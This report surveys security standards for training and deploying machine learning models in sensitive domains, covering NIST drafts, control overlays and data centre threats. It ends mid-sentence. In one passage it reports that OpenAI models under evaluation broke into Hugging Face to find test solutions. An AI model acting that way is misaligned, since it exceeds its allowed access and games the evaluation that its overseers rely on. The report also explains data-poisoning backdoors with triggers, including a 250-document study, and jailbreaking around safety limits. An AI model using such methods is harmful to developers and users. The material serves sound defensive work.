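# Information Security Standards for Machine Learning Training and Deployment in Sensitive Domains

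## What has to be protected when a model is trained and run?

Information security is the practice of keeping information, and the computers that hold it, safe from people who would read, change or block it without permission. In machine learning, this includes protecting a model's weights and training data. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the program performs well on example data. The weights of a large model can be very expensive to produce, but anyone who copies the files that contain them can run the model. The training data may also be worth stealing, and a small, well-chosen change to the data or the weights can alter what the model does later.

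Organisations use such models in defence, health care, biology, banking and power supply. These are sensitive domains because theft, tampering or failure there would do unusual harm. Security rules for the models are fragmented. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported a lack of established standards, guidelines and best practices specifically for AI data centres. The draft is not binding, and NIST took comments on it until 25 September 2026.

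### One model, from raw data to retirement

Developers start by collecting data for the model to learn from, such as text, scans or sensor readings. They train the model on accelerators, which are chips for machine learning arithmetic. The accelerators are part of a training environment, which comprises the computers, networks, data stores, software and people that produce a model. During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state from which work can resume after a failure. Many developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Developers also test the model, move it to a deployment environment (the systems on which the finished model answers requests) and eventually retire it.

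Published guides divide a model's life cycle differently. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a chapter of the American research organisation's security guide, divides it into design, development, deployment and operation. M3AAWG's *AI Model Lifecycle Security Best Common Practices* (2025), from an industry group that works against abuse of messaging systems, has separate entries for training data, training, testing, deployment and data retention. A finer division makes it easier to identify what needs protection, because each stage leaves behind something an attacker could want.

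| Stage | What an attacker could steal | What an attacker could alter | What an attacker could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Patient records, sensor logs, secret documents | Examples and their labels | The arrival of live data |
| Training | Data, training code, half-trained weights | Training code, weights | The run itself, for instance through power or cooling |
| Saving checkpoints | A nearly complete model | The state from which the run resumes | Recovery after a failure |
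| Fine-tuning | Specialised data, often the most sensitive of all | The model's behaviour, including its safety limits | Adaptation to a new job |
| Testing | Test questions and solutions | Scores | Approval for release |
| Deployment | Weights, users' requests, computing time | Inputs, instructions, the version in service | Answers to users |
| Retirement | Forgotten copies of weights, data and logs | Records of what the model did | Access to those records in a later inquiry |

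Tampering with data is probably the hardest of these to notice. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks, describe data poisoning as an adversary inserting or modifying training examples. In one form, the backdoor, the attacker plants a pattern in some training examples, such as a small mark in the corner of an image, and ties it to a wrong answer. Once the model is in service, the attacker presents an input with the same mark and gets the wrong answer. Unmarked inputs still produce normal results, so a tester who does not know the mark is likely to miss the backdoor. Developers of large models are especially vulnerable because they take much of their data from the internet, where outsiders write it.

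Checkpoints also need protection because each one is a copy of the model's weights. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in new AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks. Frequent checkpoints limit the loss, but they also make theft easier unless the developer guards the copies and deletes them in time. A checkpoint from the last days of training is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

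The management plane consists of the separate systems that start, configure, update and monitor the training machines. Servers typically have a small processor for this purpose that runs independently of the operating system. An intruder who controls this processor can change how the server starts, and malicious code at that level can survive a complete reinstallation of the software above it.

A recent break-in shows how one attack can expose several of these objects. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs models for other firms, noticed on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, the company's first notice reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October intruders went through an outside cloud provider, reached the company's development machines and ran their own workload. Greig (2026), in *AI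 company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, lists datasets, invoices and payment histories among the things they reached, and 林 adds incomplete model weights. How much a thief could do with those weights depends on which part is missing. The route is more instructive for anyone drafting rules, because it ran through a supplier's research machines, far from the service that customers see. One customer, the software company Notion, switched off a feature that relied on Fireworks.

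Test material is also a target for theft. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions.

Deploying a model exposes it to more attacks, because strangers can now send it requests. Some attackers want only the computing time. Greig quotes investigators at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant who saw criminals hijack companies' access to language models and run up charges of more than $100,000 in one day. Others want the model's abilities and can copy some of them without breaking in. In a technique called distillation, they send the model many questions, record the answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them, which encrypting the weights does not prevent.

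Users' requests are also a target. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, reports that between July and November the security firm Dragos sent about two million requests containing hidden unique web addresses and decoy passwords to widely used AI services. Outsiders later opened the addresses and used the passwords. Dragos found evidence of break-ins at providers, unauthorised reading by companies that resell access to models, and poor handling of data.

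RAND's table of controls includes decommissioning. When a model is retired, deleting the original records may not remove all the sensitive data, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them. Any remaining copy of the weights, including checkpoints, could therefore still contain parts of the records.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists group these harms into three categories, which NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) takes from US law. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information. Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction. Availability means timely and reliable access to information and use of it.

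A trained model can leak confidential information even if no one steals a file. Suppose a clinic trains a model on the records of its cancer patients and lets outsiders query it. By comparing the model's responses, an attacker may be able to infer that a particular person's record was in the training set, and therefore that the person has cancer. Vassilev and colleagues call this membership inference and warn that it can happen even when cryptography kept the data secret throughout training.

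Integrity departs further from its legal meaning. Attackers have altered the appearance of stop signs so that image recognition models classified them as speed limit signs. The attackers got the wrong output they wanted without changing any files or the models themselves. Integrity can also fail without an attacker. Defective chips sometimes return wrong results without an error message, and Guo and Tomlinson list this silent corruption among the threats to both training and use.

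In machine learning, an attacker can threaten availability by sending requests crafted to need as much computation as possible. Enough of these requests slow the service or shut it down for everyone else.

One kind of harm does not fit under confidentiality, integrity or availability. A user may write prompts that get around a model's safety limits and obtain help that the developer meant to withhold, even though the weights are still secret and unaltered and the service is running normally. Vassilev and colleagues give such misuse its own category for generative models, which produce text, images or other content, but the 2004 standard has no category for it.

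### Standards, controls and the question of who must comply

A standard is an agreed specification for repeated use. The European Union (2024) defines it in law as a technical specification from a recognised standards body "with which compliance is not compulsory". American usage is looser, since NIST's 2004 document is also called a "standard" even though federal agencies must follow it.

The smallest unit of a security standard is the control, a single safeguard or requirement. For deployment, RAND recommends the control "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorised personnel". Organisations rarely choose controls one at a time. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) offers three sets of controls, called baselines, for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An organisation picks one and then tailors it by adding,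 replacing or dropping controls, and must record its reasons.

Many organisations that would tailor a baseline in the same way can share the result as an overlay. NIST's *Overlay Overview* describes an overlay as a full set of controls, with supporting detail, for a particular community and its circumstances. Its drafters may start from a baseline or from scratch. For example, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) drafted one for supercomputers in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*.

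Whether an organization must follow any of these documents depends on the authority behind them. Federal agencies must apply a minimum set of NIST's controls, including on systems that contractors run for them. Systems defined by law as national security systems follow separate rules. The baselines are voluntary for everyone else. Guidance is also voluntary, and NIST's catalogue of attacks carries a notice that it creates no legal requirement. Laws are binding on those they cover. For example, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act requires hospitals to keep patient records confidential. Laws and contracts can also make a voluntary standard compulsory by referring to it, and standards get much of their practical force this way.

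A certificate is evidence rather than a set of rules. *Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. Separate companies issue them, and accreditation bodies vouch for those companies. Certification is usually voluntary, though ISO notes that laws or contracts require it in some industries.

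### Why one set of rules will not serve every domain

NIST's 2004 standard gives two examples of how security needs differ. For a police agency's very sensitive investigative files, it rates the potential harm from disclosure as high, meaning severe or catastrophic, and the harm from alteration or loss of access as moderate. For live sensor readings at a power plant that supplies a large military base, it rates the harm from alteration or loss of access as high and finds no harm from disclosure.

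Yet the two systems would start from the same baseline. NIST classes a system by the highest of its three ratings, so a single "high" makes it a high-impact system. NIST reasons that the three properties depend on one another, and a breach of one usually affects the others. This is a sensible starting point, but any difference between the controls for a police archive and those for a power plant then has to come from tailoring or from an overlay.

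The same holds for a model. Four organisations might download the same language model with public weights, and each fine-tune it for its own work.

The first is a hospital, which fine-tunes the model on clinical notes and fears the disclosure of patient records. The original weights are not secret, but the fine-tuned weights may contain fragments of the notes, and Guo and Tomlinson point out that it is difficult to prove a model has not memorised sensitive information. The hospital would do well to treat the fine-tuned weights like patient records, and to log and limit queries from staff and outsiders.

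When a grid operator uses the model to interpret alarms, an outsider who reads an answer gains little, but a wrong or missing answer could contribute to a blackout. The operator needs trustworthy sensor inputs, a check that the right version of the model is running, and a way to keep operating without it.

The people running a weapons programme worry that a foreign state will copy what they have built. They would want an isolated network, vetted staff and very few copies of the weights, with protections strong enough to withstand a well-funded, patient intelligence service. Some proposals use "security levels" to try to specify how strong a defence must be and which attackers it must stop.

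The biology laboratory's model has learned from data on dangerous viruses, and the laboratory fears that someone, possibly an authorised user, could misuse that knowledge. Encryption does not stop authorised users, so the laboratory has to decide who gets access, which questions the model should refuse, and perhaps which data to leave out of training. It also has to guard the weights, because a thief who runs a private copy can remove the refusals.

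These needs can conflict. A rule that shuts a model down at the first sign of a leak would suit the hospital but could cause the failure the grid operator fears. Isolation suits the weapons programme but would cut the grid operator off from live readings. Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, address these differences by asking users about their own system and recommending controls to match. That works for an organisation that wants advice, but a regulator or customer needs a firmer text that an outsider can check a system against.

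Anyone drafting these standards faces three questions. The first is what the standards should contain in each domain and which attackers they should defend against. The second is which existing catalogues, certificates and laws the drafters could build on, given that general security standards leave gaps for machine learning. The third is who could make a hospital, a utility, a defence ministry or a private AI developer comply.

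## Where do ordinary security standards fall short?

Most widely used security standards deal with company networks, cloud services and government systems. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the American think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, compares such standards with the way a training site works to find assumptions that no longer hold. It covers NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and AI Risk Management Framework, and two NIST catalogues of controls, SP 800-53 for federal systems and SP 800-171 for controlled unclassified information on contractors' systems. It also covers the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audit scheme for service companies, and the Cloud Security Alliance's control matrices.

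The researchers considered only data centres that have a single owner and a single user and train the most capable models. They concluded that the standards' drafters did not have this setting in mind, but that many of the existing controls still apply directly. They advise starting from NIST's high-impact baseline and adapting it. Such a comparison can show where a standard lacks a suitable control, but not how often attackers exploit the gap.

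### The four zones of an AI data centre

Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones: access, computing, data storage and management. They take the layout from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers, which have the same four zones but use them differently.

The access zone is where people and outside systems connect. On a supercomputer, researchers and administrators log in there, start jobs and transfer files. An AI data centre that serves a finished model also needs a gateway for requests from customers and other programs. The gateway routes each request to a suitable server, limits how much each customer can ask for and filters sensitive content. Ordinary permission checks work poorly on these requests. They suit conventional interfaces, which accept a narrow set of commands that an administrator can allow or forbid individually. A prompt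 is free-form text, so permission to send one covers almost anything a user might ask.

The computing zone holds the processors. Many supercomputers have accelerators too, but an AI data centre packs far more of them into each server and rack and links them so tightly that they work as one machine. AI accelerators calculate with less precise numbers, often 16 or 8 bits long instead of 64, to save time, memory and power. During training, the weights and data sit in fast memory attached to each accelerator. Guo and Tomlinson warn that operators often monitor these devices too little. The software also differs, as many AI sites use Kubernetes to run programs in containers, which are packages that share the host machine's operating system.

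In the storage zone, supercomputers use file systems that many processors can read at once. AI data centres keep much of their raw text, images and video in object storage, a simpler and cheaper system whose basic operations are storing and fetching items. The amount of data crossing the boundary matters more for security than the type of storage. Training sets arrive from outside, and a running model may look up company documents or live databases before it answers. Operators may also share finished models with other organisations.

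Administrators use the management zone to configure machines, schedule jobs and watch for problems. It works much as it does on a supercomputer, but administrators have more to monitor, including prompts that might hijack a model and records that a regulator may later want to see.

### Where the usual controls stop working

Conventional network defence relies on firewalls and inspection devices that examine traffic at the edge of the network and between its internal segments. But training generates most of its traffic deep inside the cluster. Each accelerator uses its own share of the data to calculate how the weights should change. The accelerators then repeatedly exchange and combine their results in short, intense bursts that can involve tens of thousands of chips. Many accelerator networks let one machine write directly into another's memory without involving the second machine's operating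 system, so security software running on that system does not detect the transfer. An inspection device in the path would delay every chip waiting for a result. The Foundation for American Innovation found that accelerator networks have no points at which to inspect traffic or enforce rules.

Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security sites could cap the speed at which data enters or leaves. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the outgoing connection carries at most ten megabits per second, copying them out would take more than nine days, which would give staff time to notice. However, a cap does nothing against sabotage from inside, and the boundary that needs defending is growing. Microsoft, for example, links data centres in different places with dedicated fibre so they can train one model together, and attackers may try to intercept traffic on such long-distance links.

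Keeping several copies of a checkpoint that staff can restore quickly, as the usual backup advice recommends, makes the model easier to steal. An intruder could also alter a checkpoint, and if the run later resumes from it, the altered weights enter training through a normal, approved procedure. The Foundation for American Innovation judged that existing standards do not sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoint systems or access to them. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system, like the servers that hold administrators' credentials. Developers can also rely less on checkpoints. Guo and Tomlinson describe a recovery method in which the surviving machines recompute only the part of a training step that a fault destroyed.

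The management controllers in the servers give an intruder a way to spread. A separate network connects them to the management zone so that administrators can restart or update thousands of machines remotely. Someone who takes over one controller may find credentials that work on others, or move from the controller into the server it manages, and can then use the same tools as the administrators. Ordinary standards already restrict administrative access, so this gap is narrower than the one in network inspection. The Foundation for American Innovation mostly recommends giving the management network higher priority, by putting it in the most protected class of systems, isolating it and vetting the suppliers of its firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device.

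Vetting is harder when there are few suppliers. A company that buys ordinary servers can demand evidence about their firmware and buy elsewhere if the evidence is poor. A buyer of advanced accelerators has few alternatives, so it has little leverage. The hardware industry has tried to write shared requirements instead. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, the Open Compute Project, an industry group, launched a scheme in 2023 in which approved outside reviewers audit hardware and firmware and publish reports. The scheme did not specify what manufacturers should build until January 2026, when the group added security requirements for each type of device.

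The Foundation for American Innovation's comparison does not cover shared hardware, which matters to any hospital or bank that rents computing power. Cloud operators may divide one accelerator among several customers, known as tenants, to keep it busy. If the operator does not clear the accelerator's memory between jobs, the next tenant may be able to read what the previous one left there. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research in which attackers corrupted a graphics processor's memory and made a model much less accurate. They describe a three-way trust problem in which tenants want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator fears malicious code from either. Their suggested remedies include confidential computing, which isolates data from the host machine during processing.

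Responding to an attack also costs more during a training run. The standard first step is to disconnect the affected machines, which can halt the run and leave the remaining machines idle. At an assumed $2 per accelerator per hour, a cluster of 50,000 costs $100,000 for every idle hour. A manager who only suspects tampering therefore has a strong reason to let the run continue. Before restarting, investigators have to work out when the tampering began so they can pick a clean checkpoint, and everything the model learned after that checkpoint is lost. The Foundation for American Innovation advises operators to write response plans for such cases in advance and to allow for long recoveries.

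It also found no shared vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering, so two companies may report the same kind of attack in ways that nobody can compare. NIST made some progress on 9 November 2026, when it published a draft by Maia Hamin under the same title as the catalogue of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues. The draft defines common terms for attacks on models, including data poisoning, for use in other standards.

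### Training data without a chain of custody

Guo and Tomlinson want a record that follows training data from its arrival to its eventual effect on the weights, similar to the chain of custody police keep to show everyone who has handled a piece of evidence. Existing controls cover part of this. For example, a digital fingerprint shows whether a file has changed since the developer received it, but not whether the file's author was honest.

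Developers also import other people's software and models. In December 2022, attackers inserted a malicious component into PyTorch, a popular machine learning toolkit. In 2024, a criminal group called NullBulge put malicious code in repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub.

In May 2025, Dataversity reports, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies issued guidance called *AI Data Security*. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* summarises it as covering the supply of data, poisoned data and data drift, in which the data a model receives in use gradually diverges from its training data. The agencies recommend ten broad steps, beginning with checks that sources are reliable and that data stay intact. The steps are voluntary, and a developer who downloads billions of web pages can't verify each author.

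*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control some percentage of a model's training data to corrupt the model. Researchers used to assume so, and this requirement would protect large models because their datasets are so big. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

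The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with proportionally more data for larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that would make the finished model produce gibberish after the trigger.

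The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. An attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, by more than 50, and the triggered models exceeded 200.

The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. An attacker who needed to supply 0.1% of the text, a figure from earlier research, would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

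The pattern held in further experiments. In one, the researchers resumed training a model of 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. In another, they fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples they needed.

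The practical implications are uncertain. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes, and more complicated behaviour might take more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later stages that make a model helpful and safe. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model in the study is also small by 2026 standards, so applying the 250-document figure to current models is an extrapolation.

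If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, a standard that tolerates a small percentage of unverified data gives little protection. Spot checks would not help much either. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, a reviewer who read 100,000 random documents from the largest training set would have about an 85% chance of finding no poison. Automatic filters can search everything and would probably catch gibberish, but an attacker with a subtler goal could write poison that reads like ordinary text. For a hospital or weapons programme that fine-tunes on its own small dataset, it is more practical to record who supplied each example and who changed it.

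### The case for fixing ordinary failings first

Many security practitioners would object that this is irrelevant, because most intruders get in through stolen passwords, outdated software and careless settings, which current standards already cover. The Fireworks AI break-in fits that description, since it involved misused credentials and went through an outside supplier.

The most detailed evidence on their side comes from Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*. Between April and July 2026, their research firm, SemiAnalysis, tested 32 clusters from 25 "neoclouds", companies that rent out accelerators. The testers used only publicly known weaknesses, some of which had been public for more than three years. At some providers, they found management networks open to customers. One provider's monitoring dashboard used a key that could retrieve every customer's logs,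 including those of banks and a national intelligence agency. At another provider, where much of the software was more than two years out of date, the testers used one account to run commands on a second account they also controlled.

These findings identify weaknesses but do not show how many thieves have used them. SemiAnalysis also rates neoclouds commercially, which gives it a stake in the subject. Its results provide little evidence about the best-defended sites. Nanos and colleagues note that the leading AI laboratories generally rent whole machines and give the cloud operator read-only access to their systems. Even so, the tests are strong evidence that a typical operator should update its software and isolate its customers from one another before it worries about exotic attacks on accelerators.

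Some of the failings were ordinary in kind but took specialist knowledge to spot, so an assessor working from a general checklist could easily miss them. Any general standard requires a cloud company to keep its customers' networks apart. On InfiniBand, a fast type of network common in AI clusters, administrators do this with special keys instead of the methods most network engineers know. One provider had created a private partition for the testers but left the default one active, and the testers could see 532 machines and connection points, some belonging to other customers. Some network cards also contain a small computer of their own. By default these cards trust whoever administers the server, which on a rented server is often the customer. Reinstalling the server's software does not clean the card, so tampering by one customer could affect the next.

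The July attack on Hugging Face also involved both an unpublished flaw and a familiar lapse. According to Nanos and colleagues, OpenAI's models discovered the flaw in a server that supplied software packages to their test environment, and installing updates promptly would not have closed it. Once inside Hugging Face, the models benefited from the company's lack of a cluster rule to reject containers with excessive privileges.

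Known breaches are also a biased sample. When a criminal hijacks computing time, the victim sees the bill. An intelligence service that copies a checkpoint leaves the original in place and has reason to keep the theft secret, so the breach is less likely to become known. The record of past incidents is therefore a poor guide for a laboratory that expects spies, though it is useful to a company worried about criminals.

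### What NIST's draft leaves out

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the buildings, the operational technology that runs power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related NIST project. It still has short entries on supply chain attacks and on insiders, including AI agents that act on their own inside a data centre, and it mentions that an attack on the cooling could stop the service.

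The parts these standards exclude matter most when the attacker is a capable state. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that AI data centres depend on some components made in China, which gives an adversary a lasting opening for tampering. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that equipment also gives off electromagnetic signals, which a well-equipped spy can sometimes read from a distance. Data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against this outside classified sites. NIST and the US military's supercomputing programme organised a workshop, *Securing AI Data Center*, on 22 and 23 July 2026, and its programme included the supply chain, power, construction, and physical and personnel security.

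NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of Guo and Tomlinson's draft by early December 2026. Even a final version would give an assessor little to check, because the document consists of a threat analysis and basic recommendations, with detailed guidelines to follow. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), observes that the draft's recommendations put more of the work on data centre operators than on model owners or tenants, and says that federal agencies may later write a finished version into their contracts.

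## How can an existing catalogue of controls be adapted?

An assessor needs requirements specific enough to check, and NIST has long published a list of them for federal computer systems. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) sorts its controls into 20 families, such as access control, physical protection and supply chain risk. Release 5.2.0 of the list, from August 2025, added and reworded several entries but did not change the baselines, according to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*.

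Each control has an identifier, a short requirement and a discussion of what the requirement means. SC-28, for example, covers information at rest, or data stored on a disk or in a database. Numbered enhancements strengthen a control. SC-28(1) adds encryption, and SC-28(2) moves the data to offline storage. Many controls also contain blanks, called parameters. In SC-28, the organisation fills in which information it will protect and whether it will protect confidentiality, integrity or both. An assessor has little to check until the organisation has done this.

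The low, moderate and high baselines are selections from this catalogue. Secureframe, a company that sells compliance software, counts 149 controls and enhancements in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate and 370 in the high. Much of the catalogue is in none of the three, so an organisation that wants those controls has to add them itself.

### Tailoring, step by step

NIST describes tailoring as a set of activities that an organisation can combine as it needs. A typical sequence has six steps.

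1. Categorise the system by the highest of its ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability.
2. Choose the baseline for that level, and check that the assumptions behind it hold.
3. Remove what does not apply. A system without wireless equipment does not need wireless controls. If the overall level is moderate but the availability rating is low, the organisation may weaken or drop some controls that support only availability, provided a risk assessment backs the change. It may not drop a control that the law requires. Where a control is needed but impractical, it can substitute another that gives comparable protection, such as extra physical security in place of a screen lock.
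4. Fill in the parameters. The chosen values then become a permanent part of the control.
5. Add controls, enhancements and guidance for risks that the baseline does not cover.
6. Record the reasons. The security plan has to account for every control in the baseline, and responsible officials approve the reasons for each one removed.

The assumptions in the second step matter a great deal for machine learning. NIST wrote the baselines for general-purpose, networked systems with several users. The baselines do not address malicious insiders, classified information or advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers who stay inside a network for a long time. Where any of these is present, NIST expects the organisation to need more controls. A weapons programme or a leading AI developer therefore cannot assume that even the high baseline is enough.

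An overlay adapts a catalogue of controls once for a whole group of similar systems. NIST advises against writing one for a single system, a case that tailoring already covers, and warns that widely different overlays on the same topic may do more harm than good.

### The supercomputing overlay

Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) finalized SP 800-234, the overlay for high-performance computing, a year after their draft. Its use is voluntary outside government. NIST's announcement of 4 May 2026 lists training AI models among the uses of the machines the overlay covers.

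The overlay starts from the 287 entries of the moderate baseline and, in the 2025 draft, adds one more, AC-10, which limits how many sessions a user can have open at once. It tailors 60 of the resulting 288 by adding guidance or discussion, sometimes for the whole machine and sometimes for one of the four zones described earlier. The other 228 are unchanged.

Several of the changes relax controls to preserve speed. SC-8, for example, protects data in transit, usually through encryption. In the draft, Guo and colleagues say that encrypting traffic between the processors may not be practical yet, and suggest using private networks that outsiders cannot reach instead. They expect encryption to become feasible as hardware improves.

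Another concession concerns IA-11, which requires users to prove their identity again after a set time or event. A scientific job may run for days, and a login prompt could disrupt it. Guo and colleagues observe that operators often set the interval to infinity and rely on measures such as a screen lock. The exemption does not apply to administrators in the management zone.

Under SC-4, the same draft closes one of the gaps from the previous section by advising the operator to clear a user's data from an accelerator before assigning it to someone else.

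Other choices suit scientific computing better than AI. The draft gives the computing and storage zones the lowest priority for logging because they produce huge logs, but in AI training those zones hold the weights and checkpoints. The draft also limits SI-7, the integrity control, to system software and information, and excludes whatever users manage themselves. A checkpoint written by a user's training job therefore seems to fall outside it. That is reasonable for a centre whose users can rerun a simulation, but a hospital that rents time there would have to protect the integrity of its checkpoints itself.

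The choice of baseline is also open to dispute. Guo and colleagues chose the moderate baseline so that the overlay would fit many kinds of site, and they let operators add to it. The Foundation for American Innovation prefers the high baseline for sites that train the most capable models.

### NIST's unfinished series for AI

In August 2025 NIST released a concept paper for COSAiS, a series of overlays for AI systems. It renamed the project COSIS on 20 October 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September, which directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents issued before the order keep their old wording.

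The project has five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which sorts cases or forecasts outcomes from past data
- using a single AI agent, a system that plans and acts with limited supervision
- using several agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers

The most detailed publication so far is an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop on 14 January. It is built around two business tasks: using sensor data to predict which machines will fail, and screening job applicants from their résumés. The résumés come from the public, so an attacker could submit a crafted one.

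NIST's method starts with the attack catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues. The drafters match each attack to controls that could counter it, identify which controls an organisation using the moderate baseline should already have, and tailor the selection to the task. For each control, they record the stages of the model's life it applies to, the attacks it addresses, the assumptions behind it and any changes made to it.

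The outline covers 11 controls in detail and lists 48 more as candidates. Five of the 11 are already in the moderate baseline. The new guidance extends AC-6, which limits each account to the access it needs, from people to software. A training pipeline, a service that answers requests and a monitoring agent would each have its own identity, with access only to particular data and models. The guidance for CM-4, which covers assessing changes before making them, includes a warning that a minor configuration change could significantly alter a model's behaviour.

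The treatment of theft is weaker. SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration, and the guidance usefully includes attackers who extract information through a model's answers. But the guidance applies the control only to deployment and maintenance, assuming that theft may matter less during training, where ordinary IT methods may prevent it. This scope is poorly suited to checkpoints, which a thief could take during training. SC-28 and SI-7, the two controls most directly relevant to stored checkpoints, are among the 48 candidates without guidance.

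NIST is behind its timetable. It first aimed to release a public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target for the introductory and predictive AI volumes to the third quarter of that year, which ended in June 2026. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October, it listed nothing newer than the outline. The volumes on generative AI, developers and agents are due after those two, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Anyone writing a standard for a training environment will have to wait for the developers' volume, which is fourth in the planned order of release, or write the standard without it.

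### Documents to use alongside the catalogue

For developers, the nearest substitute is SP 800-218A, a NIST guide to secure software development for generative AI and for foundation models with both civilian and military uses. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it identifies which parts of a model are critical for security and describes good practice for protecting them. It covers the work of building a model, whereas SP 800-53 covers the whole system and the organisation around it. If resources allow, NIST wants to map one to the other, which would let a developer show that a single safeguard meets both.

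The Cyber AI Profile is more general. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that organisations should aim for, to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and countering attacks that use AI. It can help managers set priorities, but engineers still need controls to know what to configure.

SAFE-AI, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, starts with the threats in ATLAS, MITRE's collection of attacks on AI systems, and links them to controls in SP 800-53. A drafter can use it to look for threats that an overlay has missed, although a link shows only that a control is relevant, not that it would stop the attack.

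RAND's AI Security Guide is the easiest for a newcomer to use, because it arranges controls by life-cycle stage and names what they protect. Its instruction to encrypt model weights is clearer than SC-28, which never mentions weights. However, an assessor would still want to know which copies the instruction covers, who holds the keys and how often someone checks.

### A constructed example: a hospital group's checkpoints

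In this hypothetical example, a hospital group downloads an imaging model with public weights and fine-tunes it on 300,000 chest X-rays of its own patients. Training takes six days on servers in the group's data centre. The software saves a 20-gigabyte checkpoint every hour, producing 144 checkpoints that total almost 2.9 terabytes.

The group rates the harm from disclosure as moderate, because the weights may contain memorised parts of patients' images. It also rates the harm from tampering as moderate, because the model is tested separately after training and before it is used on any patient. Losing the run would waste a week but endanger no one, so the group rates the harm from loss of availability as low. The highest of the three ratings is moderate, so this is a moderate-impact system.

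That choice brings in the right controls, including SC-28. CSF Tools' *SC-28* lists it in the moderate and high baselines but not in the low one. Because the availability rating is low, the group can also consider dropping CP-6, which supports only availability. CP-6 requires an alternate storage site for backups, so the group would have to guard a second set of checkpoints.

With its blanks filled in, SC-28 reads: Protect the *confidentiality and integrity* of the following information at rest: *all checkpoints, including temporary and backup copies, and the final fine-tuned weights*. The group applies the encryption enhancement, SC-28(1), to every disk that may hold one of these files. It then adds guidance:

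> Treat each checkpoint as a patient record. Write checkpoints only to the encrypted store, never to personal folders or a server's temporary disk. Keep the encryption keys in a service outside the training servers. Only the training job's account and two named administrators may use the keys. Keep the three newest checkpoints and one from each earlier day. Delete the others once the newest has passed its integrity check.

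At the end of the run, the group holds eight checkpoints instead of 144. SC-28 has no rule on deletion, so the group also adds SI-12(3), which covers the disposal of information after its retention period.

The first part of SI-7, with the filled-in blanks in italics, requires an organization to use integrity verification tools to detect unauthorized changes to *checkpoints, training code and the list of training images*. The second part requires it, on finding a change, to *stop the run, set the file aside, alert the security team and resume only from the newest checkpoint that passes*. SI-7(1) sets when the tools run, which here is before training resumes from any checkpoint and before anyone copies weights to the deployment environment.

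The choice of tool needs guidance too. Among the possible mechanisms, NIST lists parity checks, which catch accidental errors, and cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints of a file. An intruder who can alter a checkpoint can often replace an unsigned hash stored beside it. The group therefore adds SI-7(6), on cryptographic protection, which is not in the moderate baseline:

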